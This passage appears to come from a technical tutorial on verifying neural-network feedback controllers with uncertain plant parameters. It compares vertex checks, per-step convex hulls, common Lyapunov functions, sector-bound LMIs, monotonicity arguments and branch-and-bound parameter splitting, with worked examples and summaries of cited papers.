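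Tanabe and colleagues propose a training method that allows the worst case to lie inside the parameter range. A second network estimates the controller's performance, and they expect this estimate to have several local minima over the range, so the method tracks several candidates for the worst value at once. In the pendulum task, the worst score on the grid averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. This fits their expectation, but the standard errors are about 90 to 130, and a local minimum in the estimate may not be one in the real loop.

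Some training methods rely on tests at the boundary. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), a robot learns to grasp objects while the training range of each simulation parameter gradually widens. Whenever the controller scores above a threshold at the boundary of a range, the method moves that boundary outwards. The range starts small, so the controller passed the test at many of the values now inside it when they were at the boundary. But it did so with an earlier version of the network, and later training can undo what the network had learned.

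Training over the whole range does not guarantee good performance throughout either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a running robot trained by domain randomisation with friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.9. It did worse on that same range than a robot trained against an adversary. This may have been partly because the optimisation was difficult, and partly because a controller can exploit some parts of the range at the expense of others.

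### How typical the constructed loops are

Most of the tests with failures at an extreme vary a parameter that makes the plant harder to control towards one end of its range. The spacecraft is the clearest example. Mehta and colleagues state that no controller can land it when the engine strength is below 7.5, so difficulty at 8 is unsurprising. In the first two constructed loops, θ only moves the equilibrium to a different part of the network, and no value of θ makes the plant itself harder to stabilise.

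Many standard benchmarks cannot fail in this way because their equilibrium does not move when the parameter changes. An upright pendulum, for example, is in equilibrium at zero input whatever its mass. The equilibrium does move in tasks such as holding the level of a tank with an unknown leak or dosing a patient who clears the drug at an unknown rate. The scarcity of published interior failures is therefore weaker evidence against such failures in these tasks than in pendulums.

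The first of the three loops has the most ordinary controller. Any controller with a saturating output gets flatter towards its limits, and a constant load can push the equilibrium into the flatter part. But the first loop also fails at its nominal value, which engineers normally test first.

The second loop needs a controller that becomes steeper away from the target and then flattens again. Such a controller is less natural, although the dosing example has a similar pattern of stability with only a clipped affine rule.

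The two-step loop is the most contrived example. Its network pushes the state towards the limit, and at θ = 0.5 the push must exceed 0.75 to cause a violation. A trained network might do this in a region that training rarely visited. But an interior peak does not require a push in the wrong direction. The controller −4·ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section only pushes the state back towards zero, and x(2) still peaks in the middle of the range.

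The network's steepness limits how narrow a band of θ can be and still contain a serious failure. In the second loop, suppose the steep stretch shrinks from a length of 1 to 0.01 while all slopes stay the same. The two unstable bands of θ then cover only about 0.6 per cent of the range, but the distance between the oscillation's two states shrinks in proportion, from 1.14 to about 0.011. Such a small oscillation would not matter in many applications.

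A steeper network can produce a large violation within a narrow band of θ. If the sides of the bump in the two-step loop are ten times steeper and its height is unchanged, x(2) still reaches 1.25, but the loop is unsafe only for θ between about 0.495 and 0.505, less than 2 per cent of the range. Larger weights are enough to produce such a bump, and the network's structure does not rule one out unless training limits its slope.

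## When is it still enough to check vertices of a neural loop?

Checking the vertices of the parameter range is enough when the check at each vertex covers every state the loop could be in, not just the states in one simulated run. Once the state is fixed, the network's output is fixed too, so the averaging argument for linear plants applies. An engineer can repeat that argument at every step, or use it once to show that a Lyapunov function decreases from every state. In some loops, simulations at the vertices are enough because the state only rises or only falls as each parameter increases.

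### Taking a convex hull at every step

Suppose that A and B are affine in θ and that a set R contains every state the loop can be in at time t. From each state in R, the next state of any plant in the range is a weighted average of the vertex plants' next states. The convex hull of the vertex plants' next states, taken over all x in R, contains all these averages, so it contains the next state of every plant in the range. This hull is the enclosure for time t + 1, and the engineer can repeat the step as often as needed.

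In the two-step loop from the previous section, θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, x(0) = 1, and the network's output has a bump of height 1 at x = 0.5. After one step, the enclosure is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. For the next step, the vertex θ = 0.8 gives 0.8x + π(x), which peaks at 1.4 when x = 0.5, and the vertex θ = 0.2 gives at most 1.1. The upper bound on x(2) is therefore 1.4. The true maximum is 1.25, while simulations at the vertices reach only 0.64. The method correctly does not verify the limit of 1, since the true maximum exceeds it.

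Only θ can be restricted to its vertices here. If the calculation also used only the ends of the state interval, 0.2 and 0.8, it would miss the bump and return 0.64 again.

The gap between 1.25 and 1.4 arises because the method lets θ change between steps. Reaching 1.4 takes θ = 0.5 in the first step and θ = 0.8 in the second. The bound of 1.4 is exact if the parameter can change this way. If θ is constant, every plant in the range would satisfy a limit of 1.3, but the method's result would be inconclusive because its bound is above that limit.

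The same calculation bounds the state for all time. From any state between 0 and 1.4, both vertex plants move to another state in that interval, so the loop never leaves it. With a limit of 1.5, two vertex checks would prove the loop safe for any number of steps.

In *The propagation of parametric uncertainty via polytopes*, Barmish and Sankaran (1979) established this recursion for linear plants whose matrix entries vary independently at every step. The set of possible states need not be convex, but its hull at one step determines its hull at the next. Because a linear plant preserves averages of states, the states added by taking the hull lead only to states in the next hull. A neural network need not preserve averages, so an added state can lead outside the next hull. Suppose θ in the two-step loop could only be 0.2 or 0.8. The state would then be 0.2 or 0.8 after one step and at most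 0.64 after two. Taking the hull would still add the state 0.5 and produce the bound of 1.4.

Taking hulls also keeps the computation manageable. The 2018 paper *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* takes hulls for known plants with ReLU controllers because the exact reachable set is a union of polytopes, and over long runs there are too many of them to compute. With uncertain parameters, N vertices require N images of the enclosure at each step, whereas following every sequence of vertices over T steps would require N^T runs.

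*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) applies the idea to groups of plants that influence one another, such as a platoon of vehicles. The method bounds each vehicle's next state separately, using bounds on that vehicle's current state and its neighbours' states. Its conditions hold for every weighted average of the vertex models. Solving many small problems is also faster than treating the platoon as one large plant.

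If θ can vary during a long run, the enclosure can grow too large to be useful. For the earlier pair of linear plants with a = 0.8, alternating between the vertices makes the state grow. Any enclosure must include this growth, so its size at least doubles about every 18 steps.

### One Lyapunov function, checked from every state

With a common Lyapunov function V, it is enough to check one step of the loop instead of following it over time. In discrete time, this requires that A and B are affine in θ, that V is convex, and that all plants share an equilibrium, which they do at x = 0 because π(0) = 0. If V decreases at every vertex from every non-zero state in a region {V(x) ≤ c}, then by the same convexity argument as for linear plants, every plant in the range that starts in the region stays there and converges to zero, even if θ changes during the run.

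As an example, let x(t+1) = θx(t) + u(t), with θ between 0.6 and 1.4. The controller, u = −clip(x, −1, 1), uses two ReLUs and opposes the state with an input of magnitude at most 1. Let V(x) = |x|, which is convex.

- At θ = 1.4, a positive state moves to 0.4x up to x = 1 and to 1.4x − 1 beyond that. The result is smaller than x as long as x is below 2.5.
- At θ = 0.6, it moves to −0.4x up to x = 1 and to 0.6x − 1 beyond that. Both are smaller than x in absolute value.

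Negative states behave symmetrically, so the loop settles at zero from every start between −2.5 and 2.5, for every θ in the range. The region cannot be larger, because 2.5 is an equilibrium when θ = 1.4.

A search for a common Lyapunov function would fail for the water-tank loops from the previous section, because their equilibria differ between the vertices. Simulations at the vertices, by contrast, were falsely reassuring.

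For larger networks, a computer has to do the case analysis. Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous variables and variables restricted to 0 or 1, can represent a ReLU exactly. If the input z lies between known limits L < 0 and U > 0, then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Uδ and y ≤ z − L(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and δ = 0 forces y = 0. If V is the largest of several linear functions, the solver can maximise V(A_ix + B_iπ(x)) − 0.99V(x) over the region at each vertex i. A maximum of zero, attained at x = 0, proves that V falls by at least 1 per cent per step. The check is exact over every state in the region, but each undecided ReLU adds a binary variable, and the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

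In *Guaranteed constraint satisfaction and asymptotic closed-loop stability in learning of control laws*, Markolf and Stursberg (2025) establish safety and stability before training rather than after it. For linear plants with uncertain, time-varying matrices, they compute ellipsoids in which some controller can keep the state and make it contract. They then use the ellipsoids to define a set of safe and stabilising neural controllers from which training can choose.

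### Sector bounds turn the check into an LMI

An LMI can cover all states at once if simple inequalities replace the network's exact behaviour. Zhang and Xu (2025) do this in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* for discrete-time linear plants where every entry of A and B may vary within its own interval. They assume π(0) = 0.

Their inequalities are sector bounds. For an activation that is zero at zero, a sector with limits α and β means that the output w always lies between αz and βz, where z is the input. This is equivalent to

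(βz − w)(w − αz) ≥ 0.

For tanh with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, α is 0.997 and β is 1. If the equilibrium inputs are not zero, z and w are deviations from their equilibrium values.

Let V(x) = xᵀPx and let x⁺ be the next state. Zhang and Xu look for a positive definite P and a non-negative multiplier μ_j for each neuron j, such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ μ_j(β_jz_j − w_j)(w_j − α_jz_j) < 0

for all values of the state and the activation outputs w_j that are not all zero. In the real network, every term of the sum is non-negative, so V must fall. The condition does not use the activation functions themselves. Between activations the network is affine, so the deviations z_j and the input u are linear in x and the w_j, and the whole expression is quadratic.

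As with linear plants, the Schur complement turns this into a condition on a block matrix that is affine in A and B, so it is enough for the same P and multipliers to satisfy the condition at every vertex. A further LMI keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the set of states where the assumed bounds on the first layer's inputs hold. Every trajectory that starts in this ellipsoid then converges to zero.

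The clipped loop above gives a small example. For states between −2.4 and 2.4, clip(x, −1, 1) lies between x/2.4 and x. Treating the clip as a single activation with output w, and choosing V(x) = x² and a multiplier of 10/3, gives the condition

(θx − w)² − x² + (10/3)(x − w)(w − x/2.4) < 0.

The condition holds for all non-zero pairs (x, w) at θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.4, and therefore for every θ in between. The sector method thus recovers almost the whole region that the direct calculation found.

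If the engineer assumes states up to 3 instead, the lower sector limit becomes x/3. The condition must then cover an activation that equals x/3 everywhere, which at θ = 1.4 would multiply the state by 1.067 at every step. So no P and multiplier can satisfy the LMI, even though the real loop is stable near zero. An infeasible LMI does not show that a loop is unstable. The LMI may be infeasible because of an activation that fits the sector but does not occur in the network, a pattern of parameter changes that never happens, or the restriction to quadratic Lyapunov functions. Narrower bounds on the neurons' inputs can make the LMI feasible, but they also limit the certified region.

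### The cost of enumerating the vertices

With n state variables and m inputs, A and B together have n(n + m) entries, so Zhang and Xu's test can require up to 2^(n(n+m)) vertex conditions. For two state variables and one input, the limit is 64 conditions, and it grows very quickly with n.

They therefore derive three tests that need no enumeration. Each uses the midpoint of the interval matrices and a bound on the deviations. If an entry deviates by f, with |f| ≤ r, and contributes a term 2fpq to the inequality, then

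2fpq ≤ γr²p² + q²/γ

for any γ > 0. The right-hand side does not contain f, so it covers the whole interval at once. The solver chooses γ together with P and the multipliers. The three tests arrange these bounds differently, but Zhang and Xu prove that either all three succeed or all three fail. Success also implies that the vertex conditions hold, while the converse need not be true. The tests differ in size. For eight state variables and 32 neurons, their formulas give 452, 124 and 1,628 unknowns.

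The tests that need less computation lost little accuracy in their examples. They took a linearised pendulum whose length was known to be within 1 cm of 0.5 m, with a controller that had two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The vertex test certified a region with an area of 1.561 in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and the tests that need less computation certified 1.560. The fastest took 0.54 seconds, compared with 2.99 for the vertex test. The state limits enclose an area of 60, so the certified region is small with any of the tests.

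As in the earlier pendulum example, the model lets the coefficients that depend on the length vary independently. There are three here, so the box has eight corners, only two of which correspond to real pendulums.

A chain of carts joined by springs and dampers shows how the amount of computation grows. Each cart adds two state variables and one input, and the spring and damping constants are known to within 5 per cent.

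| Carts | Vertex test (s) | Fastest cheaper test (s) | Region volume, vertex test | Region volume, cheaper tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 | 0.142 | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 | 0.169 | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.320 | – | 22,473 |

With three carts, the test that avoids enumerating the vertices was about 4,000 times as fast and certified a region less than 1 per cent smaller. Both examples are fairly benign, with narrow parameter ranges, so the loss could be greater elsewhere. But for plants of this size, enumerating the vertices has little practical advantage.

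### Borrowing the certificate of another controller

If a network imitates a controller with a known certificate, part of the controller's proof can also apply to the network. Fabiani and Goulart assume a linear plant with polytopic uncertainty, a traditional controller, and a convex function V, the maximum of several linear functions, that shrinks by a factor r < 1 at every step throughout a region. Checking this shrinkage at the vertices is enough.

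Replacing the controller with a ReLU network changes the input by an error, which B(θ) carries into the next state. If e is the largest error in the region, then

V(x⁺) ≤ rV(x) + κe,

where κ depends on V and on the largest of the vertex matrices B_i. If e is small enough, V keeps falling until it is close to κe/(1 − r) or lower. The state then remains in a small copy of the original region.

This argument handles the parameters and the network separately. It uses the vertices only in the traditional controller's certificate and the bound on B. Finding e does not involve θ, because it compares two functions of the state. Both functions are continuous and piecewise affine, and Fabiani and Goulart compute their largest difference exactly by mixed-integer programming.

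They tested ten controllers for plants with two state variables, using networks with two hidden layers of two to four neurons each. In one test, the largest permissible error was 0.0799 and the actual error was 0.000975, so the state ends up in a copy of the original region scaled to 1.2 per cent of its width. Across the ten tests, this figure ranged from about 1 to 9 per cent. Computing the error took between 76 and 164 seconds, and took longer for regions with more sides. Results from such small networks are weak evidence about larger ones, and the method requires an existing stabilising controller. The network's advantage is speed, because the traditional controller may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

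Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2023), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also compare a controller that needs little computation with a stable one that needs much more. They give a sufficient condition for the first controller's stability, based on the worst-case difference between the two, and show how to check it by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program. They demonstrate the method on a power converter.

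### Polytopes that also cover the nonlinearity

A vertex check can still give a proof for a nonlinear plant if the polytope covers the effects of the state as well as those of the parameters. For example, the pendulum term (g/l)·sin φ, with length l between 0.5 and 1 m and angle φ between −90° and 90°, equals qφ, where q = (g/l)·(sin φ)/φ. Over this range of angles, (sin φ)/φ lies between 0.637 and 1, so q lies between 6.2 and 19.6.

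A linear plant with an uncertain coefficient q in this interval includes every pendulum at every permitted angle. If one Lyapunov function works at q = 6.2 and q = 19.6, it works for all of them, as long as the state stays within the assumed angles. Linearising only the shortest and longest pendulums at φ = 0 would give q = 19.6 and q = 9.8, missing every value below 9.8. The check must use the vertices of the outer polytope, which generally differ from those of the parameter range.

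Talukder and Kumar similarly build a polytope around linearised models of a nonlinear plant. They use it to bound how steep the network can be while stability is still guaranteed, and a training algorithm then keeps the network within that bound.

The plant model can also contain neural networks. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés (2025) write each nonlinear function f(x) as a matrix Δ(x) times x. They then treat Δ as an uncertain matrix in a set that contains every value Δ(x) takes, which turns controller design into a set of LMIs. They note that the result is conservative because the set also contains other matrices.

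### Loops that preserve order

Simulations at the vertices can be enough if the loop is monotone, meaning that a larger state never leads to a smaller next state, and increasing a given parameter always shifts the next state in the same direction. For several state variables, "larger" means at least as large in every variable.

The car with a known mass of 1000 kg and a friction coefficient c between 40 and 60 is a simple case. Its speed obeys v(t+1) = (1 − c/1000)v(t) + π(v(t))/1000. If the network's output never falls by more than 940 newtons for each extra m/s, the right-hand side increases with v for every c in this range. At positive speeds, it also decreases as c rises. So if two cars start at the same speed, the one with less friction is at least as fast after one step. It is also at least as fast after the next step, because it has less friction and starts that step at least as fast.

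As long as the speeds stay positive, every other run therefore stays between a run at c = 40 from the highest starting speed and a run at c = 60 from the lowest. The network can have any shape within the slope limit, which excludes the steep controller that made the car with average friction unstable in the earlier example.

The bump in the two-step loop violates this condition. On the bump's falling side, the network's slope is −5 and θ adds at most 0.8 to it, so a larger state leads to a smaller next state.

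Positive systems allow a similar argument in continuous time. A matrix is Metzler if none of its off-diagonal entries is negative. In a linear plant with such a matrix, a state with no negative entries stays nonnegative, because each variable can only add to the others' rates of change. Raising any entry of the matrix can then only raise the trajectory. If the plant with every entry at its upper limit is stable, so is every other plant in the range.

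Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, extend this to neural controllers. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with measurement y = Cx and input u = π(y), where B and C have no negative entries. They compute matrices γ₁ and γ₂ such that π(y) lies between γ₁y and γ₂y for all y in a given range. Let A⁻ and A⁺ contain the lower and upper limits of the entries of A. Their theorem requires that

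- A⁻ + Bγ₁C be Metzler
- A⁺ + Bγ₂C be stable.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = vᵀx, with positive weights v chosen so that V decreases under the upper matrix. Because the state never has negative entries, V decreases at least as fast under every other plant and every controller output within the bounds.

The example has three state variables and is unstable without control. The network's output lies between −3y and −2.44y for y from 0 to 4.5. The eigenvalue of the upper matrix with the largest real part is −0.32, so the loop is stable. The check uses two matrices instead of the 512 vertices of the interval matrix. In tests that included time delays, which a related theorem covers, it took about 50 microseconds. A semidefinite-programming method took 2.2 seconds to certify one configuration and could not certify the other.

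The guarantee depends on y staying in the range where the network's bounds hold. In the example, the bounds allow y to rise at first if the state starts mainly in its first variable. But because V cannot rise, y will stay below 4.5 if it starts at or below about 3.7. The Metzler condition also limits how strongly the controller can react. If γ₁ were below −4, the lower matrix would have a negative off-diagonal entry and the theorem would no longer apply.

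### Convexity in one parameter at a time

A function on a box has its maximum at a vertex if it is convex in each parameter when the others are fixed. It need not be convex in all parameters jointly. The proof is to move one parameter at a time to an end of its interval, as in the proof for the entries of 2×2 interval matrices.

Checking the vertices is enough for the product θ₁θ₂ when the parameters vary independently, because the product is affine in each factor, even though it is not jointly convex. On the unit square, its maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 1). If the parameters are confined to the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the product is 0 at both ends but 0.25 in the middle, so checking only the endpoints misses the maximum.

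The stepwise hull and the common Lyapunov function also work for plants whose matrices contain products of different parameters. Averaging over one parameter at a time shows that, from a fixed state, the next state lies in the hull of the vertex plants' next states, so the rest of each argument is unchanged.

Separate convexity can even hold over a whole run if the parameters do not affect what the network measures. Suppose that a network controls a car's speed using only the measured speed, and that the speed dynamics are known. The motor current u heats a battery, whose temperature T above its surroundings obeys

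T(t+1) = aT(t) + ru(t)².

The cooling factor a, between 0 and 1, and the heating coefficient r are uncertain. Neither affects the speed, so the sequence of currents is the same for all their values. Starting from T(0) = 0, the temperature is r times a polynomial in a with non-negative coefficients, so it is affine in r and convex in a. Simulating the four corners therefore proves a temperature limit for the whole rectangle. Here the corner with the highest a and r is enough alone, because the temperature rises with both. If the controller also reduced the current as the battery warmed up, a and r would influence the network's input, and this proof would fail.

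## How does splitting the parameter range restore a guarantee?

Parameter splitting computes bounds that hold for every parameter value in a box, instead of testing single values. A bound over the whole range is often too loose to show whether the loop is safe, so the method divides the range into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. If the bounds show that the loop is safe in every box, it is safe throughout the range. This argument does not require convexity or a linear plant.

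### The algorithm

The method keeps a list of boxes that it still has to check. At the start, the list contains only the full parameter range. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Take a box off the list and compute an enclosure of the loop's behaviour for all parameters in that box.
2. If the enclosure meets the requirement, accept the box.
3. Otherwise, simulate the loop at one point of the box, such as its midpoint. If this run violates the requirement, stop, because the loop is unsafe at that parameter value.
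4. If the run shows no violation, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the loop is verified. The proof does not depend on the simulation, but without the simulation the method would keep splitting boxes forever if the loop were unsafe.

Computer scientists call this pattern branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies it to neural feedback loops with an algorithm called CLIPPER. CLIPPER cuts the ranges of states and of the inputs to individual neurons, and does not treat plant parameters separately. Cutting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the neuron active on one side and inactive on the other, so the ReLU is linear on both. CLIPPER uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which cut would help most.

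### Why the result is a proof

At every stage, the accepted boxes and the boxes still on the list together cover the full range with no gaps, though they may overlap. This is true at the start and stays true because accepting a box only moves it from the list to the accepted boxes, and cutting a box replaces it with two that together cover it. Once the list is empty, the accepted boxes alone cover the range. The real θ therefore lies in at least one of them, and that box's enclosure contains the real run. Since the enclosure meets the requirement, so does the run.

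*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the similar argument over time that the enclosure needs. Suppose the enclosure at step t contains every reachable state. If the next enclosure contains every state that the loop can move to from a state in the current one, it contains every reachable state at step t + 1. The method returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and the splitting algorithm makes another cut when the result is UNKNOWN.

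Testing only the vertices proves nothing about the rest of a box, however small the box is. Suppose an engineer cuts the two-step loop's parameter range, 0.2 to 0.8, into 1,000 equal boxes, each 0.0006 wide, and simulates all 1,001 endpoints. Three ReLUs can produce a bump of height 1 and width 0.0005 that fits between two neighbouring endpoints near θ = 0.6. Then x(2) is at most 0.64 at every endpoint but reaches 1.36 between two of them. A finer grid would find this bump, but a narrower bump could still fit between the new endpoints. An enclosure avoids the problem because it uses the network's weights to bound the output everywhere in the box.

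Simulating individual points proves a guarantee for the whole range only if we also bound what happens between them. A Lipschitz constant gives such a bound by limiting how fast a function can change. In the original two-step loop, x(2) changes by at most 6 per unit of θ, so on a box of width w it cannot exceed its midpoint value by more than 3w. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) combines Lipschitz bounds with branch and bound for neural loops. It focuses on large input sets in few dimensions, where splitting the set directly can work better than splitting neurons.

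Vertices can still help decide where to cut. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network into cells and use a verification tool to find which actions the network can choose in each one. They first evaluate the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, the cell must contain more than one, so they cut it without running the tool, which is slow. They still run the tool if the corners agree.

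### The two-step loop with a limit of 1.5

In the two-step loop, x(1) = θ and x(2) = θ² + π(θ), where the network's output π has a bump of height 1 at θ = 0.5. If the limit is 1.5, only x(2) needs checking, because x(1) is at most 0.8. Interval arithmetic bounds θ² and π(θ) separately and adds the two bounds. Because the network is piecewise linear, its largest output on a box occurs at an end or a kink.

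| Box for θ | Largest θ² | Largest π(θ) | Bound on x(2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 | cut |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | accept |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 | cut |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.4225 | 1 | 1.4225 | accept |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.89 | accept |

Before each cut, the method simulates the midpoint. x(2) is 1.25 at θ = 0.5 and 0.67 at θ = 0.65, so neither run violates the limit. The three accepted boxes cover the whole range, which proves the loop safe. The bound for the full range was too high because it added the largest θ², at θ = 0.8, to the largest output, at θ = 0.5, although θ cannot have both values at once. Splitting the range reduces this error because θ varies less within each box.

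The first midpoint, θ = 0.5, gives 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the method stops after one simulation. In the variant whose kinks are 0.1 higher, the midpoint and both vertices pass, so the method splits the range in half. It accepts the lower half with a bound of 0.75 and finds a violation at the midpoint of the upper half, where x(2) = 1.17.

If θ is constant, splitting its range can prove a tighter limit than the convex hulls of the previous section. The hulls gave a bound of 1.4 because they let θ change between steps. Splitting the range into five boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each proves a limit of 1.3, because each box covers only a narrow range of θ.

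### When the splitting stops

The method stops if the error of the enclosure goes to zero as the box shrinks. In the two-step loop, θ² varies by at most 1.6w over a box of width w, so the interval bound exceeds the true maximum by at most 1.6w. The true maximum is 1.25, which is 0.25 below the limit of 1.5, so every box no wider than 0.156 passes. Halving the range twice gives boxes of width 0.15.

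If the error on a box of width w is at most Cw and the loop has a safety margin m, every box no wider than m/C passes. With several parameters, w is the length of the longest side, so the method has to keep cutting long sides. Finitely many cuts are therefore enough to verify any loop with a positive margin. C is often large for long runs, because each step's error carries into the next, but it does not change as the boxes shrink.

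The method also reaches an answer when the loop is unsafe. If the state exceeds the limit at some θ inside the range, it also exceeds it at all nearby values, because the final state depends continuously on θ. As long as the method always splits the largest remaining box, one of the midpoints will eventually be one of these unsafe values.

Splitting may never decide a loop whose worst case lies exactly at the limit. If x(2) must not exceed 1.25, the two-step loop is safe and every simulation passes. But a box from 0.5 to 0.5 + w has an interval bound of 1 + (0.5 + w)², which is above 1.25 for every positive w, so the method would keep splitting forever. A tool therefore needs a time limit or a smallest box size, and any boxes left when it stops are undecided.

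Some error may also remain, however finely the method splits the parameter range, if it doesn't split other uncertain quantities. When the loop can start from a set of states, an enclosure can be loose even for a single value of θ. To reduce that error, the method must also split the set of starting states, and it may have to split the ranges of any disturbances. CLIPPER can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. On two benchmarks, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start with the same number of boxes.

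Some enclosures can be tightened only by splitting the box. Many tools replace a smooth function with its Taylor polynomial around the centre of the box, plus a bound on the error. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs between about −1.57 and 1.57, so on a wider box, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse. If the box is split into small enough pieces, the series around each piece's centre converges across that piece. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) with x between −1 and 1, their degree-10 enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide.

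### Carrying a constant parameter through the run

Many verification tools accept a set of initial states but have no separate input for uncertain parameters. A standard trick is to add θ to the state:

x(t+1) = A(θ(t))x(t) + B(θ(t))π(x(t)), θ(t+1) = θ(t).

The parameter range becomes part of the set of initial states, and the network does not use the extra state. In continuous time, the second equation is dθ/dt = 0. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses the same technique for a digital controller, whose output stays constant between updates. It adds the control input to the state and sets its derivative to zero during each control cycle.

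Even when the original plant is linear, the tool must handle nonlinear plants, because θ is now a state variable and the product A(θ)x multiplies state variables by each other.

Adding θ to the state is not enough to keep the bounds tight. After one step of the two-step loop, the extended state is (x, θ) = (θ, θ), so the reachable states lie on a diagonal line. A tool that stores only an interval for each variable replaces this line with the whole square where x and θ each range from 0.2 to 0.8. The square includes the impossible state x = 0.5, θ = 0.8, which gives 1.4 as the next value of x. The enclosure no longer captures how x depends on θ, as if θ could change between steps.

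Huang and colleagues illustrate the same loss with a square in the plane. They multiply each point in the square by a fixed matrix and add the result to the original point. The sums fill a square of area 20 if the calculation uses the same point in both terms, but an octagon of area 28 if it treats the terms as independent.

Tools differ mainly in how much of this link they store.

**Intervals** store none of it. They are cheap, but the error from treating θ and x as independent returns at every step.

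**Linear bounds** enclose the state between two affine functions of the initial state, which here includes θ. CROWN, a widely used method for neural networks, computes such bounds by working backwards from the output through the layers. A tool can bound one step at a time or all T steps together, as in the single large computation that Chaudhury and colleagues describe. If it stores a box after each step, it loses the link between the state and θ. Akinwande and colleagues use such boxes by default because they are fast. Where the boxes fail to prove the requirement, the team computes linear bounds through all the steps, which keeps the link.

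**Taylor models** consist of a polynomial in the initial state and an interval for the remaining error. On the box from 0.5 to 0.65, for example, write θ = 0.575 + 0.075α, with α between −1 and 1. Then

- θ² = 0.3306 + 0.0863α + 0.0056α²
- π(θ) = 0.625 − 0.375α.

When α rises, the first expression rises and the second falls, so adding them cancels part of the variation. A Taylor model of degree one keeps the α terms and replaces 0.0056α² with an interval from 0 to 0.0056. Its bound is 1.25, the exact maximum, whereas interval arithmetic gave 1.4225. The error interval has no link to θ, so its contribution can build up over many steps.

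*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. Shen and Chou note that passing a linear Taylor model through a network layer by layer gives loose bounds, while higher-degree models take too much computation for large networks. Their method passes affine functions between the plant and network analyses without first reducing those functions to intervals.

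**Polynomial zonotopes** describe a set by polynomials in factors such as α, each between −1 and 1, so they would keep the α² term above. In the method of Huang and colleagues, every factor has an identifier. When the uncertain matrix and the state it multiplies share an identifier, their product contains α² rather than a product of two unrelated factors. If θ can change during the run, reusing the same factor across steps would be unsound, so θ needs a new factor for each step.

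Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, find that representing a set by its vertices keeps the link to the initial state under linear maps but loses it under quadratic ones. For example, the point 2 in the interval from −1 to 3 is a weighted average of the two ends, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The function 2x² maps the interval to the one from 0 to 18 and the point 2 to 8, but the same weights on 0 and 18 give 13.5. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes keep the link under both kinds of map.

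A tool that stores the enclosure as a polynomial in α can restrict α to part of its range and obtain an enclosure for a smaller box almost instantly, without repeating the reachability computation. However, the error terms remain as large as they were for the full box, so a new computation for the smaller box can give a tighter enclosure.

In the two-step loop, the choice of enclosure affects how many boxes it takes to prove the limit of 1.5. The true maximum of x(2) is 1.25.

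| Enclosure | Bound for the full range | Boxes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one neuron at a time | 3.64 | 6 |
| Intervals, exact range of the network's output | 1.64 | 3 |
| Linear bounds, one neuron at a time | 1.84 | 2 |
| Convex hull at every step, exact network | 1.40 | 1 |

The first and third rows both bound each neuron separately, so the difference between them comes from how they treat each neuron's dependence on θ. Intervals combine the largest output of one neuron with the smallest output of another, even though a single value of θ determines both.

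Tighter enclosures take longer to compute, so a method that needs fewer boxes is not always faster. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) started from bounds that were looser but much faster to compute than those of earlier semidefinite programs. Using some of the time saved to split the input set more than made up for the looseness.

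### One Lyapunov function for each piece

Splitting can also prove stability when no common Lyapunov function exists. The engineer cuts the parameter range into pieces and looks for a Lyapunov function V_i that works for every θ in piece i. A constant θ stays in one piece, so the function for that piece proves the loop stable.

The earlier pair of linear plants with a = 0.8 provides an example. With a weight λ on the first plant, the matrix is

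A(λ) = [[0.5, 0.8λ], [0.8(1 − λ), 0.5]].

Every constant plant on the segment is stable, but no single Lyapunov function works for all of them. If we split the segment at λ = 0.5, one function works for each half. The function 2x₁² + x₂² decreases for λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, so by the vertex theorem it decreases for every λ in between. By symmetry, x₁² + 2x₂² works from 0.5 to 1.

The proof fails if λ changes during the run. If λ alternates between 0 and 1, it moves from one piece to the other at every step. Each function decreases only while its own piece is active and can rise while the other piece is active. As calculated earlier, the state can then grow by 8 per cent every two steps.

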